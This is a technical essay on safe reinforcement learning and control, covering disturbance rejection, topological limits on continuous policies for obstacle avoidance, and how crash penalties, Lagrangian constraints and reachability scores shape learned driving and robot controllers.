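Take the plant $\dot x=u+d$, where $d$ is a constant push such as a steady wind, and the goal is to hold $x$ at zero. With the law $u=-kx$,

$$\dot x=-kx+d,$$

and the plant settles where the right-hand side is zero, at $x=d/k$. For $d=0.5$ and $k=2$ the error is 0.25, and it never goes away. The controller produces the opposing push it needs only by staying off target.

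A larger gain shrinks the error but cannot remove it, and the gain has an upper limit. If the controller updates 50 times a second, this loop becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds 100. Measurement noise becomes a problem at much lower gains, because the gain multiplies it too.

A bigger network does not help either. To stay at zero under a wind push $d$, any continuous memoryless law $u=\pi(x)$ must satisfy $\pi(0)=-d$, so that the command cancels the push. Because $\pi(0)$ is a single number, it can cancel only one value of $d$. If the wind is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes −0.5, no MLP that sees only $x$ can hold the plant at zero in both cases. Domain randomisation over the wind does not change this, because any choice of $\pi(0)$ leaves an error for some winds.

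One remedy is to add the accumulated error as an input. With $\dot z=x$ and $u=-2x-z$, the plant settles at $x=0$ with $z$ equal to the wind $d$. An MLP that takes both $x$ and $z$ as inputs can replace this linear law. Whether the loop comes to rest depends on the weights, but if it does, it rests at $x=0$, because $z$ keeps changing until $x$ is zero. Accumulating the error causes a problem when the actuator reaches its limit. If the motor can push with only 0.4 against a wind of 0.5, the plant drifts away and $z$ grows for as long as the wind lasts. Afterwards the large $z$ drives the plant far past the target. Engineers usually stop the accumulation while the actuator is at its limit.

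Another remedy is to stack past observations and commands, as Haarnoja and colleagues did for their four-legged robot. With a time step of length $\tau$, the plant obeys $x_{k+1}=x_k+\tau(u_k+d)$, so two successive positions and the command between them reveal the wind:

$$d=\frac{x_{k+1}-x_k}{\tau}-u_k .$$

The input has to include the past command, because without it the network cannot separate the wind's effect from the command's. Noise is a serious problem with short histories. At 50 steps a second, errors of up to 0.001 in each position can throw off the estimate of $d$ by 0.1. Comparing positions five steps apart reduces that error to 0.02. Longer histories also add inputs. For the cart-pole, the current state plus five earlier states and commands makes 29 numbers instead of 4, and the worst-case bounds on network size grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

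At each step, a recurrent network computes a new internal state from the previous one and the latest measurement, then computes the command from the new state. The accumulated error $z$ is a hand-designed internal state consisting of one number. A recurrent network can learn what to store, which helps when nobody knows in advance which hidden quantities matter. But its internal state becomes part of the closed loop, so a safety proof has to bound that state together with the plant's state, and the proof has to hold whatever the internal state is when a disturbance arrives.

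## Proofs that some safety tasks defeat every continuous controller

The approximation theorems cover only continuous control laws, in which a small enough change in state causes only a small change in command. An obstacle in the middle of a road can make the best control law discontinuous.

Suppose a car approaches the obstacle at a fixed forward speed and should pass it on the left when starting from the left side of the road, and on the right when starting from the right side. Suppose also that the car can drive through the obstacle. If a continuous policy steers, the car's sideways position when it draws level with the obstacle depends continuously on where it started. That position is left of the obstacle for starts on the far left and right of it for starts on the far right, so for some start in between, the network in effect blends "steer left" and "steer right" into "straight on"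 and the car hits the obstacle.

An MLP with ReLU or tanh units is continuous whatever its weights, so adding units or training for longer cannot help.

### A loop that cannot shrink

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove two general theorems of this kind in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The plant obeys $\dot x=f(x,\pi(x))$, and the policy $\pi$ must bring every state in a starting set to a goal set by time $T$ without entering a forbidden region. They assume that $f$ and $\pi$ are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Every ReLU or tanh network is Lipschitz.

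They call a set of safe states "contractible" if every closed curve inside it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the set. (Topologists normally use a stronger condition, that the whole set can shrink to a point.) On a plane with one obstacle, a ring of states around the obstacle is not contractible, but a patch of open ground beside the obstacle is.

The infeasibility theorem concerns a starting set that is not contractible and a goal set that is. Under the assumptions above, no continuous policy can then keep every start safe and bring every start to the goal in time. The proof follows a loop:

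1. Pick a closed curve of starting states that runs once around the obstacle, and release a copy of the plant from every point on it at the same moment.
2. Because $f$ and $\pi$ are Lipschitz, the state at time $t$ depends continuously on the start and on $t$. Neighbouring copies stay neighbours, so the copies always form a closed curve.
3. If the policy is safe, no copy ever enters the obstacle. The curve moves and stretches like a rubber band around a post, but it cannot come off.
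4. At time $T$ every copy is in the goal set, where any closed curve can shrink to a point through safe states.
5. The motion followed by the shrinking would therefore take the original curve to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

The suboptimality theorem concerns the best trajectory from each starting state, computed separately for each state. If the set of all state-time pairs on these trajectories is not contractible, no continuous policy can produce all the trajectories.

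The car in mid-road falls under the suboptimality theorem. The infeasibility theorem does not apply because the car's starting states form a contractible strip across the road behind the obstacle. But a loop that follows the left-hand route to the goal, crosses the goal and comes back along the right-hand route encloses the obstacle. If a continuous policy used both routes and were safe from all the starts in between, the trajectories from those starts would fill the loop with safe states. The loop could then shrink to a point without leaving the safe states, which is impossible because it encloses the obstacle. A continuous policy that is safe from every start therefore can't use both routes. It can always pass on the left, and Zou and colleagues draw such a policy. They therefore go too far in their abstract when they claim that a safe policy must be discontinuous whenever the safe states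 surround a hole.

Under the theorem, no continuous controller can guarantee both safety and on-time arrival, but a robot can still avoid a crash by halting in front of the obstacle and missing the deadline. A crash is unavoidable for a plant that cannot stop, or cannot stop soon enough.

### What the trained policies did

Zou and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 256 units on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, the car had to get round a stationary obstacle and return to its original line. In the second, a vehicle approached from the left, and the car had to accelerate ahead of it or brake and let it pass. They compared a policy trained with SAC, one trained with a distributional version of SAC whose critic predicts the spread of returns as well as the average, and their own mixture policy.

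The mixture policy outputs two bell curves over commands and a probability for each, and the car executes the centre of the more probable one. Both centres and both probabilities vary continuously with the state, but the command jumps from one centre to the other when one probability overtakes the other.

During training, distributional SAC and the mixture policy earned similar returns, both higher than SAC's, and seemed to respect the constraints from randomly drawn starts. Zou and colleagues found a difference when they plotted the command against the starting position. Near the middle of the road, both continuous policies changed smoothly from left steering to right steering and so drove straight ahead, whereas the mixture policy switched abruptly. They then ran the obstacle task from the centre and from 0.01 metres to either side. The mixture policy steered to one side each time, while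 the smooth transition of distributional SAC led to a constraint violation.

They repeated the comparison on a wheeled robot that followed a straight line at 0.3 metres a second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it from a central start. With the mixture policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. They don't report the number of runs, so the trial shows that the failure can happen on hardware but doesn't measure how often.

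### Obstructions that control theory already knew

Zou and colleagues describe their work as the first to identify the mechanism, which is true at most within reinforcement learning. In his 1990s survey *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag illustrates the same problem with a dog that has to reach a motionless cat on the other side of an obstacle. He calls the need for a discontinuous decision fairly obvious and derives it from a theorem of John Milnor. If a sufficiently smooth policy makes a point stable, the set of states from which the plant ends up at that point must be a smoothly deformed copy of ordinary space, without holes. The obstacle is a rectangle cut out of the plane, which leaves a hole, so no such policy can bring the dog to the cat from every starting point.

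Milnor's theorem also covers a case that checking loops does not detect. Suppose a drone has to get past a ball hanging in mid-air. Any loop around the ball can slip over the top and shrink to a point, so the free space is contractible in the sense of Zou and colleagues. But it is not a deformed copy of ordinary space, and any continuous policy still fails from some starting point.

The hole can also come from the way a variable is measured. An angle, for example, is a point on a circle. Suppose a continuous policy turns a wheel towards a target angle, clockwise from one side and anticlockwise from the other. The command must also be zero at some other angle, and a wheel that starts there stays there. Treating the angle as an ordinary number that can exceed 360 degrees removes this second stopping point, but a wheel at 350 degrees with a target of 0 then turns back 350 degrees instead of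 forward 10.

In 1983, Roger Brockett found a different obstruction, which comes from the equations of motion. If a continuous policy makes the plant $\dot x=f(x,u)$ settle stably at a rest point with zero command, then $f$ must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction, using only states near the rest point and commands near zero.

Sontag's example is a shopping cart with position $(x_1,x_2)$ and heading $\theta$:

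$$\dot x_1=u_1\cos\theta,\qquad \dot x_2=u_1\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=u_2 .$$

For parking at the origin with $\theta=0$, Brockett's condition requires that the cart can produce the velocity $(0,\varepsilon,0)$, directly sideways. The cart cannot do this, because for headings near zero, $\dot x_1=0$ forces $u_1=0$, and then $\dot x_2=0$ too. So no continuous policy that reads only the current state can park the cart stably. A driver can park it by turning, driving and turning back, but must first choose which way to turn.

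The proof uses a function $V$ that decreases along every trajectory, which any stable closed loop has. On the edge of a region $V\le c$, the velocity $F(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ therefore points inwards, and so does $F(x)-z$ for any small enough constant vector $z$. A continuous velocity field that points inwards everywhere on the edge of such a region must vanish somewhere inside it, so $F(x)=z$ at some state in the region. Hence $f$ can produce the velocity $z$.

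Brockett's condition concerns coming to rest, but the same argument extends to safe sets. Kvalheim and Koditschek made the first such extension in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021), according to de Sa and Ames, whose *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a simpler derivation for barrier functions. Suppose the cart has a bounded safe set with a smooth edge and no holes, and the set allows headings up to 60 degrees either side of zero. If a continuous policy pushed the cart strictly inwards everywhere on the edge, the subtraction argument would require a directly sideways velocity. The cart cannot produce one, so no such policy exists. The cart can nevertheless stay safe by not moving.

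Brockett's obstruction is easier to overcome than the problem of avoiding an obstacle. Sontag reports a general result by Jean-Michel Coron that a policy that reads a clock as well as the state can often stabilise plants which, like the cart, stay still when the command is zero. *Exponential Stabilization of Nonholonomic Systems by means of Oscillating Controls* (2015) constructs such a policy for a standard three-variable version of the cart, and it works from every starting state. A clock does not help with the car in mid-road, because the loop argument needs only that the state at time $t$ depend continuously on the starting state. This remains true if the network also reads a clock or carries a continuous internal state, as an ordinary recurrent network does.

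### How much a thin set of failures matters

The size of the failing set depends on how steep the network is. Let the car move forward at 1 metre a second towards an obstacle 1 metre ahead that extends 0.3 metres either side of the centre line. The policy sets the sideways speed, with a limit of 1 metre a second. If $y$ is the distance left of centre, a simple continuous policy is $u=\mathrm{clip}(ky,-1,1)$. Until the clipping begins,

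$$y(t)=y_0e^{kt},$$

so the car moves away from the centre line exponentially but never leaves it if it starts exactly there.

With $k=2$, the car clears the obstacle only if it starts at least $0.3e^{-2}\approx0.041$ metres off centre. With $k=10$, the clipping begins at $y=0.1$, and the car covers the last 0.2 metres in 0.2 seconds. That leaves 0.8 seconds to reach $y=0.1$, so the car must start more than $0.1e^{-8}$ metres off centre, or about 0.03 millimetres. If starts are spread evenly over 1 metre either side of centre, the policy with $k=2$ crashes in 4% of runs and the policy with $k=10$ in about 1 run in 30,000. A thousand random tests would most likely miss the failures of the $k=10$ policy.

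The width never reaches zero, because the forbidden region in the theorems doesn't include its boundary, so if one start leads into it, all sufficiently close starts do too.

Real starting positions are not spread evenly, though. Good lane-keeping steers a car toward the centre line, which takes it toward the failing band if the obstacle is also on that line. The wheeled robot of Zou and colleagues was in this situation because it was following a line with the obstacle in the middle of it.

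Gusts would usually keep a car that starts exactly in the centre from crashing, because any small push gets it moving to one side. But for each sequence of gusts, the final position still depends continuously on the start, so some other start fails. With $k=10$, a steady push of 0.1 metres a second to the left moves the failing band 1 centimetre to the right. If starts are evenly spread, random gusts leave the overall crash rate about the same.

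Updating the command only 50 times a second does not help a continuous policy either. With $k=10$, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per cycle, slightly more slowly than before, and the failing band widens to about 0.07 millimetres.

Sensor errors are more dangerous. If the measured position can be wrong by just under 1 centimetre, the error can, in the worst case, cancel the true deviation for the whole approach. The network's input then stays at zero, and the steep policy fails from every start within almost 1 centimetre of the centre. Such errors may be very improbable, but a hard constraint under a stated error bound must hold even when they occur.

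Sensor errors can make a policy that jumps fail in a different way from a continuous one. If the vehicle is slightly left of centre and the sensor places it on the right, the policy steers it right, back towards the middle, and the next error can send it left again. de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) produced this failure in simulation in *Hysteresis-Based RL*. They trained a deep Q-network to steer a vehicle past an obstacle by estimating the value of each of five sideways speeds and picking the best. Its commands can jump, so the continuity theorems don't apply to it. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle went round the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but crashed when it started on the line.

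How often a discontinuous controller updates affects how well it tolerates measurement errors. Take a policy that always moves sideways at full speed, left or right according to the measured position. At 50 cycles a second the example car shifts 2 centimetres per cycle. An error below 1 centimetre can send it the wrong way once, but after that the car is too far to one side for such an error to reverse its direction again. At 1,000 cycles a second it shifts only 1 millimetre per cycle, and the same errors can hold it in front of the obstacle. Sontag states the general result: discontinuous feedback can tolerate small measurement errors if the controller samples fast enough to keep the plant stable but slowly enough that errors don't make it switch back and forth. *Delay effects on the discontinuous stabilization of the nonholonomic integrator* (2026) reports a related effect, in which adding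 a delay to a discontinuous controller enlarged the set of states it could stabilise.

### Ways to commit to a side

The simplest remedy is a fixed rule such as "always pass on the left". An ordinary MLP can follow it, but cars starting on the right-hand side of the road must take a longer route. A car that starts too far right and too close to the obstacle may not have room to get across, and the rule does not work when the possible starting positions surround the obstacle.

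The mixture policy keeps the short routes but is more complicated to train, because training with the usual SAC objective tends to produce a policy that covers only one side. Zou and colleagues add a second term that rewards covering both, and estimating it requires an extra sampling procedure. They also cap the steepness of the network, so that the jump comes from the choice between the two bell curves and not from an almost vertical slope. The designer has to fix the number of bell curves in advance. Since the policy has no memory, it can switch sides at every cycle, so noise near the switching line can trap it as it trapped the Q-network.

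Adding a small memory to the controller fixes that. De Priester and colleagues first train one policy and find the states where it sends neighbouring trajectories in opposite directions. They split the state space there into two regions, extend the regions until they overlap, and train a separate policy for each. One stored bit records which policy is active, and the controller switches only when the plant leaves that policy's region. This is hysteresis, which also stops a thermostat from clicking on and off around its set temperature. Under the same noise, the vehicle cleared the obstacle from all five starts tested, whichever policy was active initially.

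The method works only if the overlap is wider than the measurement error. Both policies must also be safe throughout the overlap, so a car slightly right of centre must still have room to pass on the left. De Priester and colleagues argue that the second round of training takes no more computation than the first, because each new policy starts from the old one and no longer has to learn a jump.

Switching can also do harm. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) tested learned controllers on a laboratory cart-pole and warns that badly designed switching between swing-up and balancing can cause rapid oscillation, wear out the actuator and destabilise the system. In *SAC-MoE* (2025), a simulated car drove through areas with two different sets of dynamics. Switching between two policies, each trained for one set, earned less reward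 than using one of them throughout, because the policies kept interrupting each other.

Random choice is another possible way out, but only if the choice is discrete. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, extend the continuity argument to large robot policies that turn random noise into an action through a continuous map. Here the state stays fixed and the noise varies. If some noise values produce a safe left turn and others a safe right turn, the values in between produce unsafe actions, and these have positive probability. Suppose a gap of $2W$ separates the safe left and right actions, both sides are equally likely, and the action changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise. Their bound then works out to

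$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action})\ \ge\ \Pr\left(|Z|<W/L\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For $W/L=0.1$ this is 8%. A smoother map has a smaller $L$ and makes matters worse, although designers usually want smoothness because it helps training and gives steadier motion.

As a remedy, Soh and Lim suggest making a discrete choice before generating the action, for example by having a higher-level planner pick the side. The low-level network then receives "left" or "right" as an input and can be continuous for each. Soh and Lim note that this shifts the difficulty to the planner. It has to choose an open side and keep to it unless the obstacle moves. If the obstacle moves, the planner needs a rule for changing sides that has enough hysteresis to withstand sensor errors and leaves the car enough distance to complete the turn.

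## Analysis of the reward objective and what it does not guarantee

Even where a safe policy exists and a network can represent it, training favours whichever policy earns the highest expected return. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a safe route that earns 90 points, or a fast route that earns 100 but ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips. If a crash costs 1,000 points, the fast route is worth

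$$100-0.001\times 1{,}000=99,$$

so the optimal policy takes it. A penalty of 1,000 looks severe next to a reward of 100, but multiplied by the crash probability it comes to a single point. The safe route wins only if the penalty exceeds 10,000, which is the 10 points gained by speed divided by 0.001.

### A penalty sets a price on crashing

Even a penalty above 10,000 does not rule out crashes. With a penalty of 20,000, the fast route is worth 80 and is no longer the best choice. But if the vehicle can drive the same route a little more carefully and crash once in 4,000 trips, the route is worth 95 and is the best choice again.

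Usually a vehicle can choose among many speeds. Let $v$ run from 0 (the safe option) to 1 (the fast one), with a reward of $90+10v$ and a crash probability of $0.001v^2$. With a crash penalty of $C$, the expected return is

$$90+10v-0.001\,C\,v^2,$$

and for any $C$ above 5,000 the best speed is $v=5{,}000/C$. A penalty of 10,000 gives half speed and one crash in 4,000 trips. A penalty of 100,000 gives one crash in 400,000. No finite penalty brings the best speed to zero, because near $v=0$ the risk shrinks faster than the gain. If the crash probability were $0.001v$ instead, the best speed would drop to zero as soon as $C$ passed 10,000. So whether a large penalty is enough depends on how risk behaves close to the safe option, which designers seldom know.

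Discounting reduces the weight of late crashes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 500 steps ahead keeps only about 0.7% of its weight. Suppose a fast route earns 10 extra points immediately but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash 500 steps later. The crash penalty must exceed about 1.5 million points before the slower route has the higher expected return. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 preserves 61% of the weight, but the return then depends on many more random events and is harder to estimate.

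The algorithm also has to discover the risk by sampling. A batch of 100 trips on the fast route contains no crash about 90% of the time, and in such a batch the fast route looks 10 points better, however large the penalty. With a penalty of 20,000, the return on that route has a standard deviation of about 630 points, while the true difference between the routes is 10. Reducing the standard error of the mean return to 10 points takes about 4,000 trips.

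### Budgets and multipliers

A designer can also state how much risk is tolerable and let an algorithm find the price. In a constrained MDP, the tolerable risk is the cost budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected total cost, usually discounted. The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

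$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so PPO or SAC can do it. The method alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when the policy has budget to spare.

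The duality gap measures the error introduced by replacing the constraints with penalties weighted by $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, the highest value of $\mathcal L$ is an upper bound on the best return achievable within the budget. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value, and the gap is the difference between it and the best achievable return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

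The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, and some policy achieves any weighted average of two policies' shares. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost budget, so the duality gap is zero even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

In the two-route example with a limit of one crash per 2,000 trips, the best policy within the limit takes the fast route on a random half of the trips and earns 95 points on average. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, the expected crash penalty on the fast route is 10 points, which cancels its advantage. $\mathcal L$ then equals 95, so the gap is zero, consistent with the theorem. But at this $\lambda$, $\mathcal L$ equals 95 for every policy, including the one that always takes the fast route and crashes twice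 as often as the limit allows. The policy that maximizes $\mathcal L$ always takes the fast route if $\lambda$ is slightly lower and never takes it if $\lambda$ is slightly higher.

Representing the policy with a network adds a further error. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ at every state, the bound of Paternain and colleagues on the loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 10, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 11 out of a maximum return of 100. They concede that most policy networks do not meet this condition because they output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A single Gaussian, for example, cannot make both left and right more likely than the actions between them.

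Their numerical example used a lookup table instead of a network. An agent could cross a grid by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learned to use the safe bridge. When they made groups of squares share one action rule, the gap widened, and with the largest groups the agent learned no successful policy.

The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must cope with the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. An engineer who distrusts the simulator faces the same kind of uncertainty.

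### When no weighting produces the right policy

The tie between the two routes is a common problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with a robot that patrols three regions. From $R_0$ the robot must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it may stay or return to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, which gives each region a third of the robot's time.

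One could try to obtain this behaviour from a weighted sum of rewards that gives 1 point for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ at every opportunity and spends half its time there. The other half is too little for two regions that need two thirds between them.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy moves to a region with that weight and stays there.
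- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the best policies stop visiting the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step earns 1 point wherever the robot is, so every policy is optimal.

Therefore, no choice of weights singles out the right policy. This is consistent with the zero gap, which means that the two problems have the same optimal value. At $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the time shares add up to 1, and subtracting the two required thirds leaves a Lagrangian of $\tfrac13$, the best achievable share of time in $R_0$. The solutions of the constrained problem maximise the Lagrangian, but many unacceptable policies can too.

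Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires a stochastic policy. When it does, a deterministic policy and a stochastic one must both be optimal at the right multiplier, so they tie.

In practice the multiplier keeps oscillating around the tie, and the policy changes with it. In 400,000 short runs of the patrol with the ordinary Lagrangian method, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, and the policy responded only after about 390,000. The policies met the requirements on average, but no single policy met them. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest network may therefore get a robot that neglects one of the regions.

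Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the policy receives $\lambda$ as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for many of its values. During operation, the controller continues to update $\lambda$ from the time actually spent in each region. A neglected region's multiplier rises until the policy switches to that region, and then it falls. The multiplier records the shortfall, much like the accumulated error that lets a controller cancel a steady wind. With some memory, the patrol does not need to choose regions at random, because the cycle $R_0,R_1,R_1,R_0,R_2,R_2$ spends a third of the time in each region.

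The guarantee covers the long-run time average. The robot meets every requirement with probability one if some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, the rewards are bounded, and each measurement period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's averages. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

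A constraint on a time average works much better for a patrol than for preventing crashes. With a budget of one crash per 2,000 trips, a crash raises the multiplier by almost $\eta$, and each crash-free trip lowers it by $\eta/2{,}000$. The controller therefore drives more cautiously for up to about 2,000 trips, after which the constraint allows another crash.

### When a finite penalty is enough

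A hard constraint corresponds to a budget of zero. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, and a non-negative cost cannot be below zero. Yet the zero-budget problem is easier in one respect. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and as good as the best policy that obeys the constraint.

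Their argument uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some sequence of commands avoids failure forever. It is the largest control-invariant set, meaning a set in which some permitted action always keeps the system inside. Once outside the kernel, the plant will eventually fail, like a car that is already too close to a wall to stop. A policy that never leaves the kernel never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty lowers the value of states outside the kernel without changing the value of safe behaviour. Once the penalty exceeds any reward a policy could gain by leaving the kernel, no optimal policy leaves it.

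Let $T$ be the longest time, in steps, that any policy can put off failure from a doomed state. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, their general formula implies that a penalty $p$ is large enough when

$$p>\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac1\gamma\right).$$

The bracket is an upper limit on the gain from leaving the kernel, and the factor in front compensates for the discounting of the penalty. For $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of 68 when $T=50$ and about 15,300 when $T=500$. This is why they advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure. For a cart-pole, that means applying the penalty as soon as the pole leans too far for any permitted force to catch it, rather than when it lands on the cart.

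The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest adequate penalty for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 point for every step near the target altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite also earned points in states where it was moving too fast to be saved. A reward that subtracted points for high speed and thrust required a penalty of at least 136.

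The theorem assumes deterministic physics and a fixed limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. In continuous time, this limit rules out plants whose equations are Lipschitz, the usual assumption in control, because a pole that has only just become impossible to save can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, and that real failures take a limited time. The satellite met the condition only because they had reduced its states to a finite grid.

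They expect the result to extend to disturbed plants if some policy stays safe under every disturbance. The vehicle with adjustable speed shows that this condition is not sufficient. It has a safe option that never crashes, but its best speed is above zero for every finite penalty. An extension would also have to exclude actions that earn extra reward with an arbitrarily small probability of crashing.

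Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open for an MLP. Their proof sets the value of each state independently, whereas a network's weights affect its commands in many states at once. The safe optimal policy may also be discontinuous, as it can be for a car facing an obstacle in the middle of the road, and no MLP can reproduce a discontinuous policy, whatever the penalty. They also warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so the penalty required in theory may be too large for training in practice.

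### Scoring the worst moment of a run

Another way to express a hard constraint is to stop adding up costs. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) define a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the state violates the limit, and score a policy by its worst future moment:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t).$$

For the cart that must stay within 0.35 metres of the centre, $h=|x|-0.35$. If the cart is 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 metres from the centre at successive steps, the worst value of $h$ is $+0.05$ and the run fails. The same run would pass under a budget of one violated step per run. The worst value also gives warning before a violation, because it is higher for a run that comes within a centimetre of the limit than for one that stays near the centre, while a cost that only counts violations is zero for both.

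A critic can learn this score much as it learns a return, because the worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst value from the next state on:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max\big(h(s),\,V_h^\pi(s')\big).$$

The method then maximises the return subject to $V_h^\pi(s)\le 0$ at every starting state in the viability kernel. A single multiplier can't enforce a separate constraint at each state, so another network outputs a multiplier for each one. Outside the kernel, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value, so at those states the policy is trained to keep the violation small, regardless of the return.

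They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy satisfies all the constraints and that the critic, policy and multiplier are updated at suitably different rates. They acknowledge that a real plant with a continuous state does not meet these conditions. If gusts are random, the designer also has to decide how to define $V_h$, because the worst constraint value in each run, averaged over runs, can be below zero even when some runs fail.

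Discounting returns in the training rule. To make learning converge, the critic's target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),V_h(s')\big),$$

which mixes a little of the present margin into the score at every step. Suppose the cart waits at 0.30 metres, where $h=-0.05$, for 100 steps and then overruns the limit by 5 centimetres. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted score at the start of the wait is about

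$$-0.05+0.99^{100}\times 0.10\approx-0.013.$$

This is negative, so the rule classifies the start as safe even though a violation occurs 100 steps later. A $\gamma$ of 0.999 would give $+0.04$, and the rule would correctly flag the start as unsafe.

In simulation, the learned safe set closely matched the numerically computed one for a plant with two state variables. On the quadrotor task from the suite by Yuan and colleagues, the final policy kept the quadrotor within its altitude limits. The method explores the edge of the safe set, so violations were frequent early in training. It therefore addresses the safety of the finished policy but not safety during training.

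### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Designers of driving rewards have mostly used weighted sums. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out what some of those sums imply. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for missing information. They applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

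| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain unsafe hints about how to drive, as well as measuring results? | 13 of 19 contained such hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | 0 of 9 did |
| Can a policy exploit a loophole? | No blatant case; one car clung to the centre of the track |
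| Does it omit something that matters? | Examples only, no count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Examples only, no count |
| Did the designers tune it until the trained policy looked good? | 8 of 8 who described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | 1 of 10 was |

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate scored the crashed car higher, mostly because they rewarded progress along the way.

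The risk check calculates how often a car can crash before staying parked has a higher expected reward than driving. Suppose arriving earns 100, crashing earns −900 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected reward when 90% of trips succeed, or nine completed trips for every crash. If the route is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 9.5 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for each of nine rewards and compared the results with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest reward, driving scores higher than staying parked for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 do.

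The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, since it multiplies the ordinary accident rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards. Neither point makes much difference to a 2,000-fold gap. The calculation also ignores discounting, which would further reduce the weight of distant crashes. Nearly all the projects used discounting in training.

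Designers use mild penalties because a beginner policy crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may learn only not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then gradually raising the training penalty to that value. A Lagrangian multiplier that starts at zero also raises the penalty during training, but its final level depends on the constraint limit.

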